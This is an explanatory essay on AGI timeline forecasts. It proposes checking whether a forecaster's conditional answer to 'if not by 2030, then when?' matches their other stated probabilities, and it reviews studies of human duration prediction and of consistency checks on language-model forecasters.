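A sceptic can make a good case that these misses count against near dates for AGI. Forecasts about AI have missed too. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Treating that as a median and applying 61 years of failure, as for Bhabha, gives a median wait of 81 more years and an 11% chance in the next ten. The heads of AI companies also gain from predicting near dates, as Musk did, because the predictions help them raise money. And self-driving cars gave impressive demonstrations years before they could carry passengers without a human driver, so impressive AI systems may be as far from AGI as those early cars were from a taxi service.

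The usual reply is that measured progress is faster in AI than in fusion. The best magnetic fusion result dates from 1997, while the length of task that AI systems can complete has been doubling within months. On this view, missed dates matter a lot when progress has stalled and little when it is fast, because measured progress is then better evidence than the passing of time.

Fusion's history weakens the reply, because Post's forecast failed even though measured progress was fast. In 1968 Soviet researchers announced that their tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic machine, had reached 10 million degrees and held its plasma for up to 20 thousandths of a second. Spitzer's largest machine had reached one million degrees and held its plasma for one thousandth of a second. British scientists confirmed the Soviet result in 1969, and laboratories around the world began building tokamaks. Two years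 later, Post published his chart, which showed commercial fusion by 1990.

Fusion scientists knew their target, because physics specifies the temperature, density and confinement time at which a plasma sustains itself. Nobody knows what score on any AI test corresponds to AGI, and people disagree about what the term means. Fast-rising test scores are therefore weaker evidence that AGI is near than the tokamak results were for fusion power, which is the sceptic's strongest point.

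In fusion, the intermediate milestones also came late. The National Ignition Facility took about 15 years longer than planned to come close to break-even, and ITER's schedule is still slipping. In AI, several recent milestones came earlier than careful people expected, including ARC-AGI scores that Chollet had predicted would take longer, and the median Metaculus forecast for general AI has moved decades closer. A fixed discount based on fusion would push AI forecasts later, even though these forecasters have recently erred mostly by expecting progress too late.

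However, AI has beaten forecasts most often on test scores, and a car that drives well in a demonstration has also passed a test. Steps that involve real use are a better guide to which history applies. Someone who gives a year for AGI can usually name two or three things that should happen first, such as an AI system running a long project at a company without people having to step in, and say when. If those earlier dates start to slip, the forecaster can push back the AGI forecast before that year arrives.

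## Ask "if not by 2030, then when?" and compute what the answer should be

Few forecasters say in advance what they will believe if their date passes without the event. But the chances a forecaster gives for several dates already imply an answer, and anyone can check it against the answer the forecaster gives when asked directly.

### The procedure

1. Fix the event and write out each date in full. Here "by 2030" means by the end of 31 December 2030.
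2. Ask for the chance of arrival by several dates, such as 2030, 2035, 2040 and 2100.
3. In a later session, without showing the first answers, ask: "Suppose the event has not happened by the end of 2030, and you know nothing else about those years. What is the chance that it happens by the end of 2040?"
4. Compute the implied answer by rescaling: (chance by 2040 − chance by 2030) / (1 − chance by 2030).
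5. Compare the two, allowing for a margin of error chosen beforehand.

The check is most useful for people who expect an early arrival, because a sceptic's forecast should barely change. The post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that AGI needs scientific breakthroughs that could easily take decades. Someone who agrees might give AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 20% chance by 2040, which implies 19% by 2040 if 2030 passes without it. If they still said 20%, the difference would be too small to show that they had forgotten to update.

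### A forecaster who says 50%, 80% and 30%

Suppose a forecaster in late 2026 gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2040. The forecaster then says that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, it has a 30% chance of arriving by 2040. The first two answers imply that this chance should be (80 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 60%, so at least one of the three numbers has to change.

| Repair | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2040 if not by 2030 | Average yearly chance, 2027–2030 | Average yearly chance, 2031–2040 |
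|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the 2040 figure | 50% | 65% | 30% | 16% | 3.5% |
| Raise the conditional answer | 50% | 80% | 60% | 16% | 8.8% |

Lowering the 2040 figure to 65% means believing that the next four years are exceptional and that the yearly chance then falls by more than three-quarters. Raising the conditional answer to 60% means believing that the yearly chance falls by a little under half, so the 2030s are still more likely than not to bring AGI if the 2020s don't. (The forecaster could also keep the last two answers and raise the 2030 figure to 71%, but few people would mean that.)

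The forecaster can't tell from arithmetic alone which repair is right, but the reasons behind the forecast may help. Someone who expects growth in computing power to slow around 2030, and the hazard to fall by 63% as a result, would give about a 47% chance of AGI by 2040 if it has not arrived by 2030. They would then have to change both numbers, to 47% and about 74%.

### Where the mismatch comes from

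The simplest explanation is that the forecaster subtracted 50 from 80 and forgot to rescale. In that case, 30% is the correct answer to a different question, the chance that AGI arrives after 2030 *and* by 2040.

Question writers make the same mistake. On Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, the question *Aging cured by 2040 if AGI by 2030?* pays out "yes" only if both happen. A commenter told the writer that this is "AND, not IF", and that a real "if" question would be cancelled if AGI did not arrive in time. Traders gave the question as written 19%. If they also thought AGI had a 66% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, their probability of a cure by 2040 given AGI by 2030 would be 0.19/0.66, or 29%.

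The forecaster may also have two unstated hypotheses in mind. Suppose there is a 50% chance that present methods are enough, in which case AGI arrives by 2030, and a 50% chance that something is missing, in which case there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2040. If 2030 passes without AGI, only the second hypothesis is left, so 30% is the right conditional answer. The mistake was the 80% by 2040, since the two hypotheses together give 50% + 15% = 65%. The forecaster probably got the 80% by extending a trend that only the first hypothesis supports.

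A third possibility is that the forecaster imagined a reason for the delay. 80,000 Hours lists an economic crisis, a conflict over Taiwan and a regulatory crackdown among the events that could delay larger training runs by several years. Someone told to suppose that AGI has not arrived by 2030 may picture one of these and answer as though it had certainly happened. The table shows how much this changes the answer.

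| State of AI research | Belief today | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 | Belief if no AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 if not by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues normally | 80% | 60% | 90% | 64% | 75% |
| Held back by a slump or a ban | 20% | 10% | 40% | 36% | 33% |
| Overall | 100% | 50% | 80% | 100% | 60% |

If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, the chance of a slump or ban should rise from 20% to 36%, because the absence of AGI is evidence that something held the research back. But a forecaster who considers only the slump or ban will answer 33%.

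So the supposition should be only that the event has not happened. The forecast can also take account of anything this makes more likely, in proportion to how much more likely it becomes. The LessWrong forecaster romeo does this when estimating how fast chips will improve "conditional on no AGI by 2045". Among other effects, he expects that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink, making computing on the same hardware about four times cheaper. Suppositions can also raise a forecast. In a comment on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one of its writers explains that their 46% chance of a huge expansion in chip production assumes that earlier steps towards AGI have succeeded. Without that assumption, the figure would be "much, much lower".

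The original and conditional forecasts must cover the same possibilities. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance by 2034, and 75% by 2045, that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. These figures imply a 50% chance by 2045 if such AI has not arrived by 2034. But they assume no nuclear war and no international pause on AI research, and he separately gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before people lose the ability to stop a hostile AI. If 2034 passes without such AI, a pause could well be the reason, and his forecast doesn't cover that case. Someone who gives less than 50% because a pause might have happened is not being inconsistent, because they are answering a broader question.

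### Published forecasts

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports April and May answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

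These dates already assume that AGI arrives this century, so the first step is to multiply each chance by 80%.

| Date | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance | Chance by 2100 if AGI has not arrived by this date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 75% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 50% |

A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 would therefore be wrong, because their forecasts imply only a 40% chance by then. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. If 2039 passes without AGI, the median moves to 2065, because the original forecast put a 20% chance on AGI by 2039 and half of the remaining 80% falls between 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it arrives by then, so their chance by 2100 would also fall to 67% if 2047 passed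 without AGI.

The panel's figures give only a range of answers to "if not by 2030, then when?", because the earliest date the panel reports is 2039. The chance by 2030 must be between 0 and 20%, so the chance by 2050, if it hasn't happened by 2030, is between 25% and 40%.

The event depends partly on a vote. The AGI the panel has in mind must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. As with the Metaculus questions, the event would come late if people were slow to recognise that AGI had arrived.

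Other forecasters have given enough dates to compute an answer. Ord's essay for Forethought puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, with a median of 2038. By "transformative" he means powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were wrong, and already doubling the rate of scientific progress. A 2026 copy of Metaculus's harder question gives a median of November 2030 and a range of March 2028 to October 2036, which normally covers the middle half of the forecast. Other readings that year were later, so these dates are rough. In 2025, the series of Manifold markets that includes *Will we get AGI before 2030?* used the same criteria for each year and gave AGI a 61% chance before 2030 and 73% before 2034.

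| Forecast | Chance by an early date | Chance by a later date | Implied chance by the later date if the early one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 20% by 2039 | 40% by 2050 | 25% |
| Ord, for Forethought | 20% by 2031 | 50% by 2038 | 38% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 50% by 2034 | 75% by 2045 | 50% |
| Metaculus | 50% by November 2030 | 75% by October 2036 | 50% |
| Manifold | 61% before 2030 | 73% before 2034 | 31% |

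The rows use different definitions, so they answer different questions. Each row shows what that forecaster or group should say if asked separately, "If not by 2030, then when?", and hardly anyone seems to have asked them. The Information reports that the two largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, have questions on whether OpenAI will announce AGI within the next year. A question with only one date can't be used for this check.

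Manifold's yearly markets contained a mistake visible without a second question. They gave AGI a 69% chance of arriving before 2032 and the same chance of arriving before 2033. This implied no chance of it arriving during 2032, yet the markets gave it a 13% chance in 2033 if it had not arrived by then. A trader who bought "before 2033" and sold "before 2032" at those prices could not have lost, and would have won if AGI arrived in 2032. Thinly traded markets, especially those using play money, can leave such mistakes uncorrected.

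### Panel medians are not one person's beliefs

A panel's medians can fail the check even if every member passes it. The three forecasters below are all coherent.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2040 if not by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 80% | 29% |
| B | 20% | 44% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 85% | 70% |
| Median of each column | 50% | 80% | 30% |

The medians are the same as the incoherent forecaster's answers, though nobody on the panel made a mistake. Each column's median comes from a different person, so the three numbers need not be consistent. The 67% computed from the expert medians has the same weakness because it combines the median chance before 2100 with the median year, and the two may come from experts who disagree about both.

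You can check a panel by asking every member both kinds of question and computing each person's mismatch separately. You can get a coherent summary by averaging the members' chances for each date and calculating the conditional chance from those averages. Here the averages are 47% by 2030 and 70% by 2040, which imply a 42% chance by 2040 if it hasn't happened by 2030.

### Writing the questions

A forecaster who remembers the first answers can calculate the conditional one from them, which tests only arithmetic. The two kinds of question should therefore be asked in separate sessions, with unrelated questions in between. Surveys can be long enough to include these, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. For an AI model, a separate session means a new conversation with no record of the first. Half of the forecasters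 should get the conditional question first, because an early answer can anchor later ones.

Asking about several cut-off dates is better than asking about one. A forecaster who is coherent for 2028 and 2035 but not for 2030 may be relying on a story about 2030, such as the end of the growth in computing power. The wording of the dates also matters. The creator of Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* had to clarify that "by" meant "before", so an arrival in July 2027 would not count as "by 2027". For the forecaster who gives 50% by the end of 2030, a constant yearly chance would put only 41% before the start of 2030, so misreading the date by one year changes the answer by 9 percentage points.

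The margin of error should depend on the numbers. People usually round to the nearest 5%, so "50%" could mean anything from 47.5% to 52.5%, and "80%" anything from 77.5% to 82.5%. The implied answer could then be anywhere between 53% and 67%, so a margin of about 10 points is reasonable, and an answer of 30% is far outside it. Someone who says 90% by 2030 and 95% by 2040 is much harder to test, because the same rounding allows any conditional answer from 0 to 80%. They should give figures to the nearest 1%, or answer in odds.

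Each question should also resolve, so that someone can later check the answer's accuracy. Metaculus's conditional pairs are suitable for this. Each pair asks for one forecast if a condition holds and another if it doesn't, then cancels the forecast whose condition failed. In one pair, 15 forecasters gave a median AGI date of May 2030 if three AI labs constrained their systems' capabilities before 2026, and April 2028 if they did not. The condition resolved "no", so Metaculus annulled the May 2030 forecast. For the check, the condition would be "no AGI by the end of 2030". If AGI arrives by then, the conditional forecast will be annulled and nobody will learn how good it was.

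Finally, the question has to ask for a probability. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) pointed out that an early version of the expert survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030. An answer of "70% slow" could come from someone 70% sure that everyone will choose "slow", or from someone certain that 70% of the panel will choose it. The institute had reported these shares as probabilities, and it revised its report after the criticism, according to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

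### Coherent and wrong

The check only compares a forecaster's numbers with one another, so anyone can run it on a forecast for 2040 today, without knowing when the event will happen. For the same reason, passing it is weak evidence that the forecast is any good. A forecaster who says 1% by 2030, 2% by 2040, and 1% by 2040 if not by 2030 passes, and so does one who answers the same three questions with 90%, 99% and 90%. Both forecasts can't be close to the truth, but the check doesn't help us choose between them.

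Failing the check is more informative than passing it, because it shows that the forecaster can't believe all of their stated numbers. Anyone using the forecast for a decision should ask which number the forecaster would defend. A plan for the 2030s that relies on the 60% might be a mistake if the forecaster meant the 30%.

The implied answer is also worth keeping until the date passes. Suppose a forecaster now accepts a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 if it hasn't arrived by January 2031. When that month comes without AGI, the forecaster says 75%. The odds have doubled from 1.5:1 to 3:1, and the years without AGI can't explain the increase because the 60% already allowed for them. The forecaster should be able to name something seen between 2027 and 2030 that was twice as likely if AGI was coming in the 2030s as if it wasn't.

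## Test people and AI models: what the experiments found

Researchers have published hardly any experiments in which they asked people or AI models "if not by 2030, then when?" and compared the answer with the same person's or model's other forecasts. In similar experiments, psychologists have asked people to predict how long something will last from how long it has lasted so far, and computer scientists have checked whether a model's answers to related questions agree.

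### Guessing the total from the part so far

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how long an 18-year-old man will live, or how much a film will earn in total if it has taken $10 million so far. Each student answered one question on each of five topics, with one of five starting values. The researchers collected real totals, including the takings of 5,302 films and the reigns of 126 pharaohs, and used them as priors to calculate the best answers.

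| Topic | Spread of the real totals | Best prediction | Students' median answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life spans, film running times | Bell curve | About the average at first, later a little more than the present value | Matched |
| Film takings, lengths of poems | Power law | The present value times a constant | Matched |
| Terms in the US House of Representatives | A hump with an exponential tail | The present value plus a constant | Matched |
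| Reigns of pharaohs | A hump with an exponential tail | The present value plus a constant | Slightly too high |

Gott's rule doubles every starting value, so it would give the 18-year-old a life of 36 years. It did not fit the students' answers.

The students knew the shape of the prior for pharaohs' reigns but not its scale. Another 35 students guessed that a typical reign lasted 30 years, about twice the real figure. A forecaster who believed that should add about 12 years to the reign so far, but one using the real record should add 6 or 7.

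Nobody had good data on how long people wait on hold to a telephone box office, so the researchers inferred the prior from the students' answers. The best fit was a power law with an exponent of 2.43, under which the total wait is about 1.33 times the wait so far. Someone who has held for 3 minutes expects to wait 4 in total, and someone who has held for 23 expects about 31. This is the Lindy effect. Because the researchers fitted the prior to the answers, it describes what the students believed but can't show that they were right.

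The "best" answers also assume that a student is equally likely to hear about a film at any point in its takings. Caves objected to Gott's use of a similar assumption, and it doesn't suit someone who has followed a wait from its start. The assumption changes the answer a lot for power laws. The researchers' best estimate for a film that has taken $40 million is about $60 million. Deleting the totals below $40 million from the same power law and rescaling would instead give a median above $100 million.

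### One person watching one event

Each student saw only one starting value per topic, so the experiment can't show whether any of them would revise a prediction correctly as time passed. The good results are also medians of many students' answers. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, a reply with the same title as the original paper, suggested that the accuracy came mainly from combining answers, and built simpler models of individual guessing to support this. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, objected more broadly that researchers had often adjusted such explanations after seeing the results.

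A more relevant experiment followed people's forecasts while an event was still going on. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025) analyses 401 predictions from a forecasting tournament of how long an epidemic would last. Many were close to the rational benchmark, and some were much longer than it. The predicted total duration rose until about halfway through the forecasting period, then fell, then rose again at the end.

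Elapsed time alone can explain the rises but not the fall, because ruling out dates that have passed never shortens the expected total time. When the forecasts fell, the forecasters must have been responding to news about the epidemic, unless the people answering had changed. Studies of real events usually have this problem, because news arrives as time passes and the forecasts alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

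### Learning when to stop waiting

In laboratory tasks, researchers can ensure that people get no news while they wait. The psychologists Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable studied how long people keep waiting for a reward that arrives after an unpredictable delay. *Multiple Facets of Value-Based Decision Making in Major Depressive Disorder* describes a version in which participants can leave the cursor in a box marked "Wait for 30¢" or move it to one marked "Take 2¢" and start again. In one seven-minute block, participants earn more by waiting however long the reward takes, while in the other they earn more by giving up if it has not come by a certain point.

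*The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence* reports a test on about 120 people, each assigned to one kind of environment. The researchers measured patience with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the method used earlier for open conjectures. It suits this task because a reward that arrives after five seconds shows only that the person would have waited at least five. People learned to wait less where long waits were not worthwhile. Stressed participants in the environment that favored long waits ended up waiting 6.45 seconds longer than stressed participants in the other one. Stress made no difference to how well people adjusted.

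People can learn what a long wait means by going through many waits and seeing how each one ends. Falk's students got no such practice and mostly failed to update when they found drawers empty. Someone forecasting AGI doesn't get that practice either.

### Language models and durations

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses some of the same duration questions, about poems, pharaohs and films, to find the prior behind an AI model's answers. The model is asked for a single number each time.

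*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) tested how well models predict the time their own work takes. Each model estimated how many seconds it would need for a task and was then timed. The correlation between estimated and actual time was 0.55 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.35 for the older GPT-4o. Their median estimates were four to six times too long, at tens of seconds or minutes for work that took a few seconds. Two small open models showed no significant correlation. The models seem to have estimated how long the task would take a person. A model that makes the same substitution when asked about AI research would overestimate how long it takes, though nobody has tested that.

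### Checking a forecaster who knows more than the judge

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed looking for contradictions in forecasts, which a judge can spot without knowing the right answer. This makes it possible to find faults in a forecast for 2040 without waiting until then.

One experiment applied the idea to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any person. Rotating a board that has no pawns can't change who is winning, but in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, rotation changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even an amateur could see that at least one of the two evaluations had to be badly wrong.

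They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long since replaced, for forecasts on 380 questions with 1,220 variants.

| Check | What should hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording the question leaves the answer alone | 31% | 13% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts for 2025 to 2040 move only in the possible direction | 42% | 16% |
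| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 69% | 59% |

The monotonicity check is the test most like forecasting for a series of deadlines. One question was how many people will have climbed Everest by each of five different years, a number that can't fall. GPT-4's answers badly broke the expected pattern on about one question in six.

The scoring exaggerates how much harder conditional questions, in the last row, are than the rest. The researchers took the square root of the mismatch before applying the same cut-off of 0.2, so a gap of only 4 points between the two products counted as strong, whereas for negation the gap had to exceed 20 points.

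### Conditional questions and a trader's profit

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, replace these separate measures with a common one. They treat a model's probabilities as prices and calculate the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. Giving an event 50% and its opposite 60% scores about 0.01, and the researchers count scores of 0.01 or more as failures.

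Three of their ten checks use conditional questions. One asks for the chance of P, the chance of Q if P happens, and the chance of both. The first two should multiply to give the third. Another splits a forecast by whether a second event happens. If the second event is arrival by 2030, this tests answers to "if not by 2030, then when?" The forecaster described earlier, who answered 50% by 2030, 80% by 2040, and 30% by 2040 if not by 2030, scores about 0.029 on the trader's measure, nearly three times the threshold.

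OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed the multiplication check on 41% of question sets from forecasting sites and 66% of sets from news articles. Across forecasters, inconsistency on this check was correlated with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened. A perfect Brier score is zero, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. The correlation was 0.92 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on those from news articles. The error rate on a general knowledge test had weaker correlations with the Brier score, 0.55 and 0.38.

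The check that matches the question about 2030 did much worse, with correlations of 0.20 and −0.11. A second scoring method gave 0.77 and 0.06. These figures are unstable because they come from only a few forecasters, but they are a reason not to assume that a model is accurate because it passes this check.

### What newer models do

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, most of them from 2026, on 100 cases. In each case, the model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and estimated the chance that the next one would fall within a given range. They asked about 14 overlapping events, each in a separate session, and computed the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's estimates. This profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar of bets for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much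 less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Part of that agreement is probably automatic, because random errors in a model's answers both raise its Brier score and make the answers contradict one another. An error that all the answers share, such as expecting everything ten years too early, raises the Brier score without creating any contradiction. Consistency checks are therefore good at finding random errors but can't detect a shared bias, which is the larger worry for AGI dates.

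The scatter depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so chance explains little of its inconsistency. Telling it that the user had a gut feeling of "around 70%" made it much less coherent, and even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a noticeable effect. Naming the company or adding a news headline also made it less coherent. But when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events into one query, the contradictions almost disappeared.

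This may explain a more favorable result. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to different outcomes of the same event and found most of them highly consistent. If the models saw the outcomes side by side, they had the easier version of the task.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked for a stock's return on a single day 2, 5 or 10 years ahead, assuming the company was still listed by then. GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions were between three and four times as large as when it forecast the next day's return. Andrews and Sarkar did not ask how likely the company was to stay listed that long, so the test can't show whether the model's conditional and unconditional forecasts are consistent.

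### Whether agreement improves a forecast

There is a mathematical argument for making forecasts consistent. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, though the second can't be more likely than the first. Moving both to 45% lowers the total squared error whatever the result. If the candidate loses, the total falls from 0.410 to 0.405. The gain is guaranteed but small, and one forecast can still get worse, as the 40% does here.

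The same holds for the forecaster of AGI. The trader's calculation corrects the numbers to 56% by 2030, 73% by 2040, and 39% by 2040 if not by 2030. These are consistent with one another, and their total score under a logarithmic scoring rule is better than that of the original three whatever happens. But they are a compromise that fits neither a belief that the 2020s are exceptional nor a belief that the 2030s are nearly as promising, so a forecaster who knows why the original numbers clashed can do better.

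Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrects a model's answers in this way. The answers became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. They first had GPT-5.1, with access to news search, answer each question along with related ones, including chains in which each event implies the next. Questions about whether something will happen by successively later deadlines form such a chain, because if it happens by one deadline, it has also happened by every later one.

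| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in violations on chains |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to reconcile the answers, using GPT-5.1's reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Move to the nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model asked to reconcile the answers | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods both removed every contradiction on the chains, but one made the forecasts slightly better and the other made them worse. Consistency alone can't be what improves accuracy. The average of ten runs did well without any attempt at consistency, probably because it cancels scattered errors. The trained model's improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7% when it could see only the probabilities and not the reasoning. GPT-5.1 had collected different evidence for each related question, and combining that evidence did most of the work.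 (The training also rewarded accuracy on past questions, so the model may have learned more than how to reconcile.)

Yuan and colleagues did not include conditional questions. A forecaster copying their method for AGI dates should therefore read the reasons for each date before adjusting any number. If the 2030 answer discusses computing power and the 2040 answer discusses missing breakthroughs, each leaves out a relevant factor that the other includes.

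### Passing by arithmetic

A model can also pass the check by working out one answer from another. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Failures on strong negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those on Bayes' rule from 59% to 69%, so the improvement did not extend to these other checks.

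A forecaster who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question still passes the negation check, the paraphrase check and the general form of the check that splits a forecast by another event. But their answers for different deadlines contradict each other. A 50% chance by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2040 if the event hasn't happened by 2030, imply a 75% chance by 2040, not 50%.

A forecasting system can be built so that its forecasts for different deadlines always agree. *Split the Labor* (2026) describes a model that divides the coming year into seven periods. For each period, it estimates the chances of success, failure and no result yet, assuming no result came earlier. Multiplying and adding these estimates gives the chance of success by any deadline, as with the hazards in Kokotajlo's forecast. Because every deadline uses the same estimates, the forecasts can't contradict one another,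 and the "if not by then" forecasts come directly from the estimates for later periods. The model will always pass a coherence test, so its hazards can only be judged against real outcomes.

### Forecasts that change as time passes

All these checks compare answers given at one time. Other studies look at how a model's probability changes. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the principle that a rational forecaster should not expect their probability to rise or fall on average, because a forecaster who expected to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident today. It tests whether a model's prior probability predicts the direction of its update. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that earlier work found modern language models breaking this principle in controlled experiments. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares models' updates on stated evidence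 with the updates Bayes' rule requires.

Applying this principle to awaited events means counting the cases in which the event happened. The earlier forecaster, who gave 30% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, lowers the 2040 forecast to 43% if the event hasn't happened by 2030 and raises it to 100% if it has. The average is 0.7 × 43% + 0.3 × 100%, or 60%, which equals the original forecast, as the principle requires. A researcher who looked only at events that hadn't happened yet would see every forecast for a fixed deadline drift downwards, and might wrongly call the drift irrational.

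A direct test of "if not by X" would be easy to run because prediction markets already list events with several deadlines. Researchers could run the earlier procedure on a model with two of those deadlines, then wait for the first date and keep only the events that had not happened. For each remaining event, they would have the model's direct answer and a forecast calculated from its probabilities for the two deadlines. After the second date, they could compare the Brier scores of the two sets of forecasts. With deadlines a few weeks apart, the results would arrive within months. If the calculated forecasts did better, users would know to ask a model for the probability by each deadline and calculate the conditional probability themselves.
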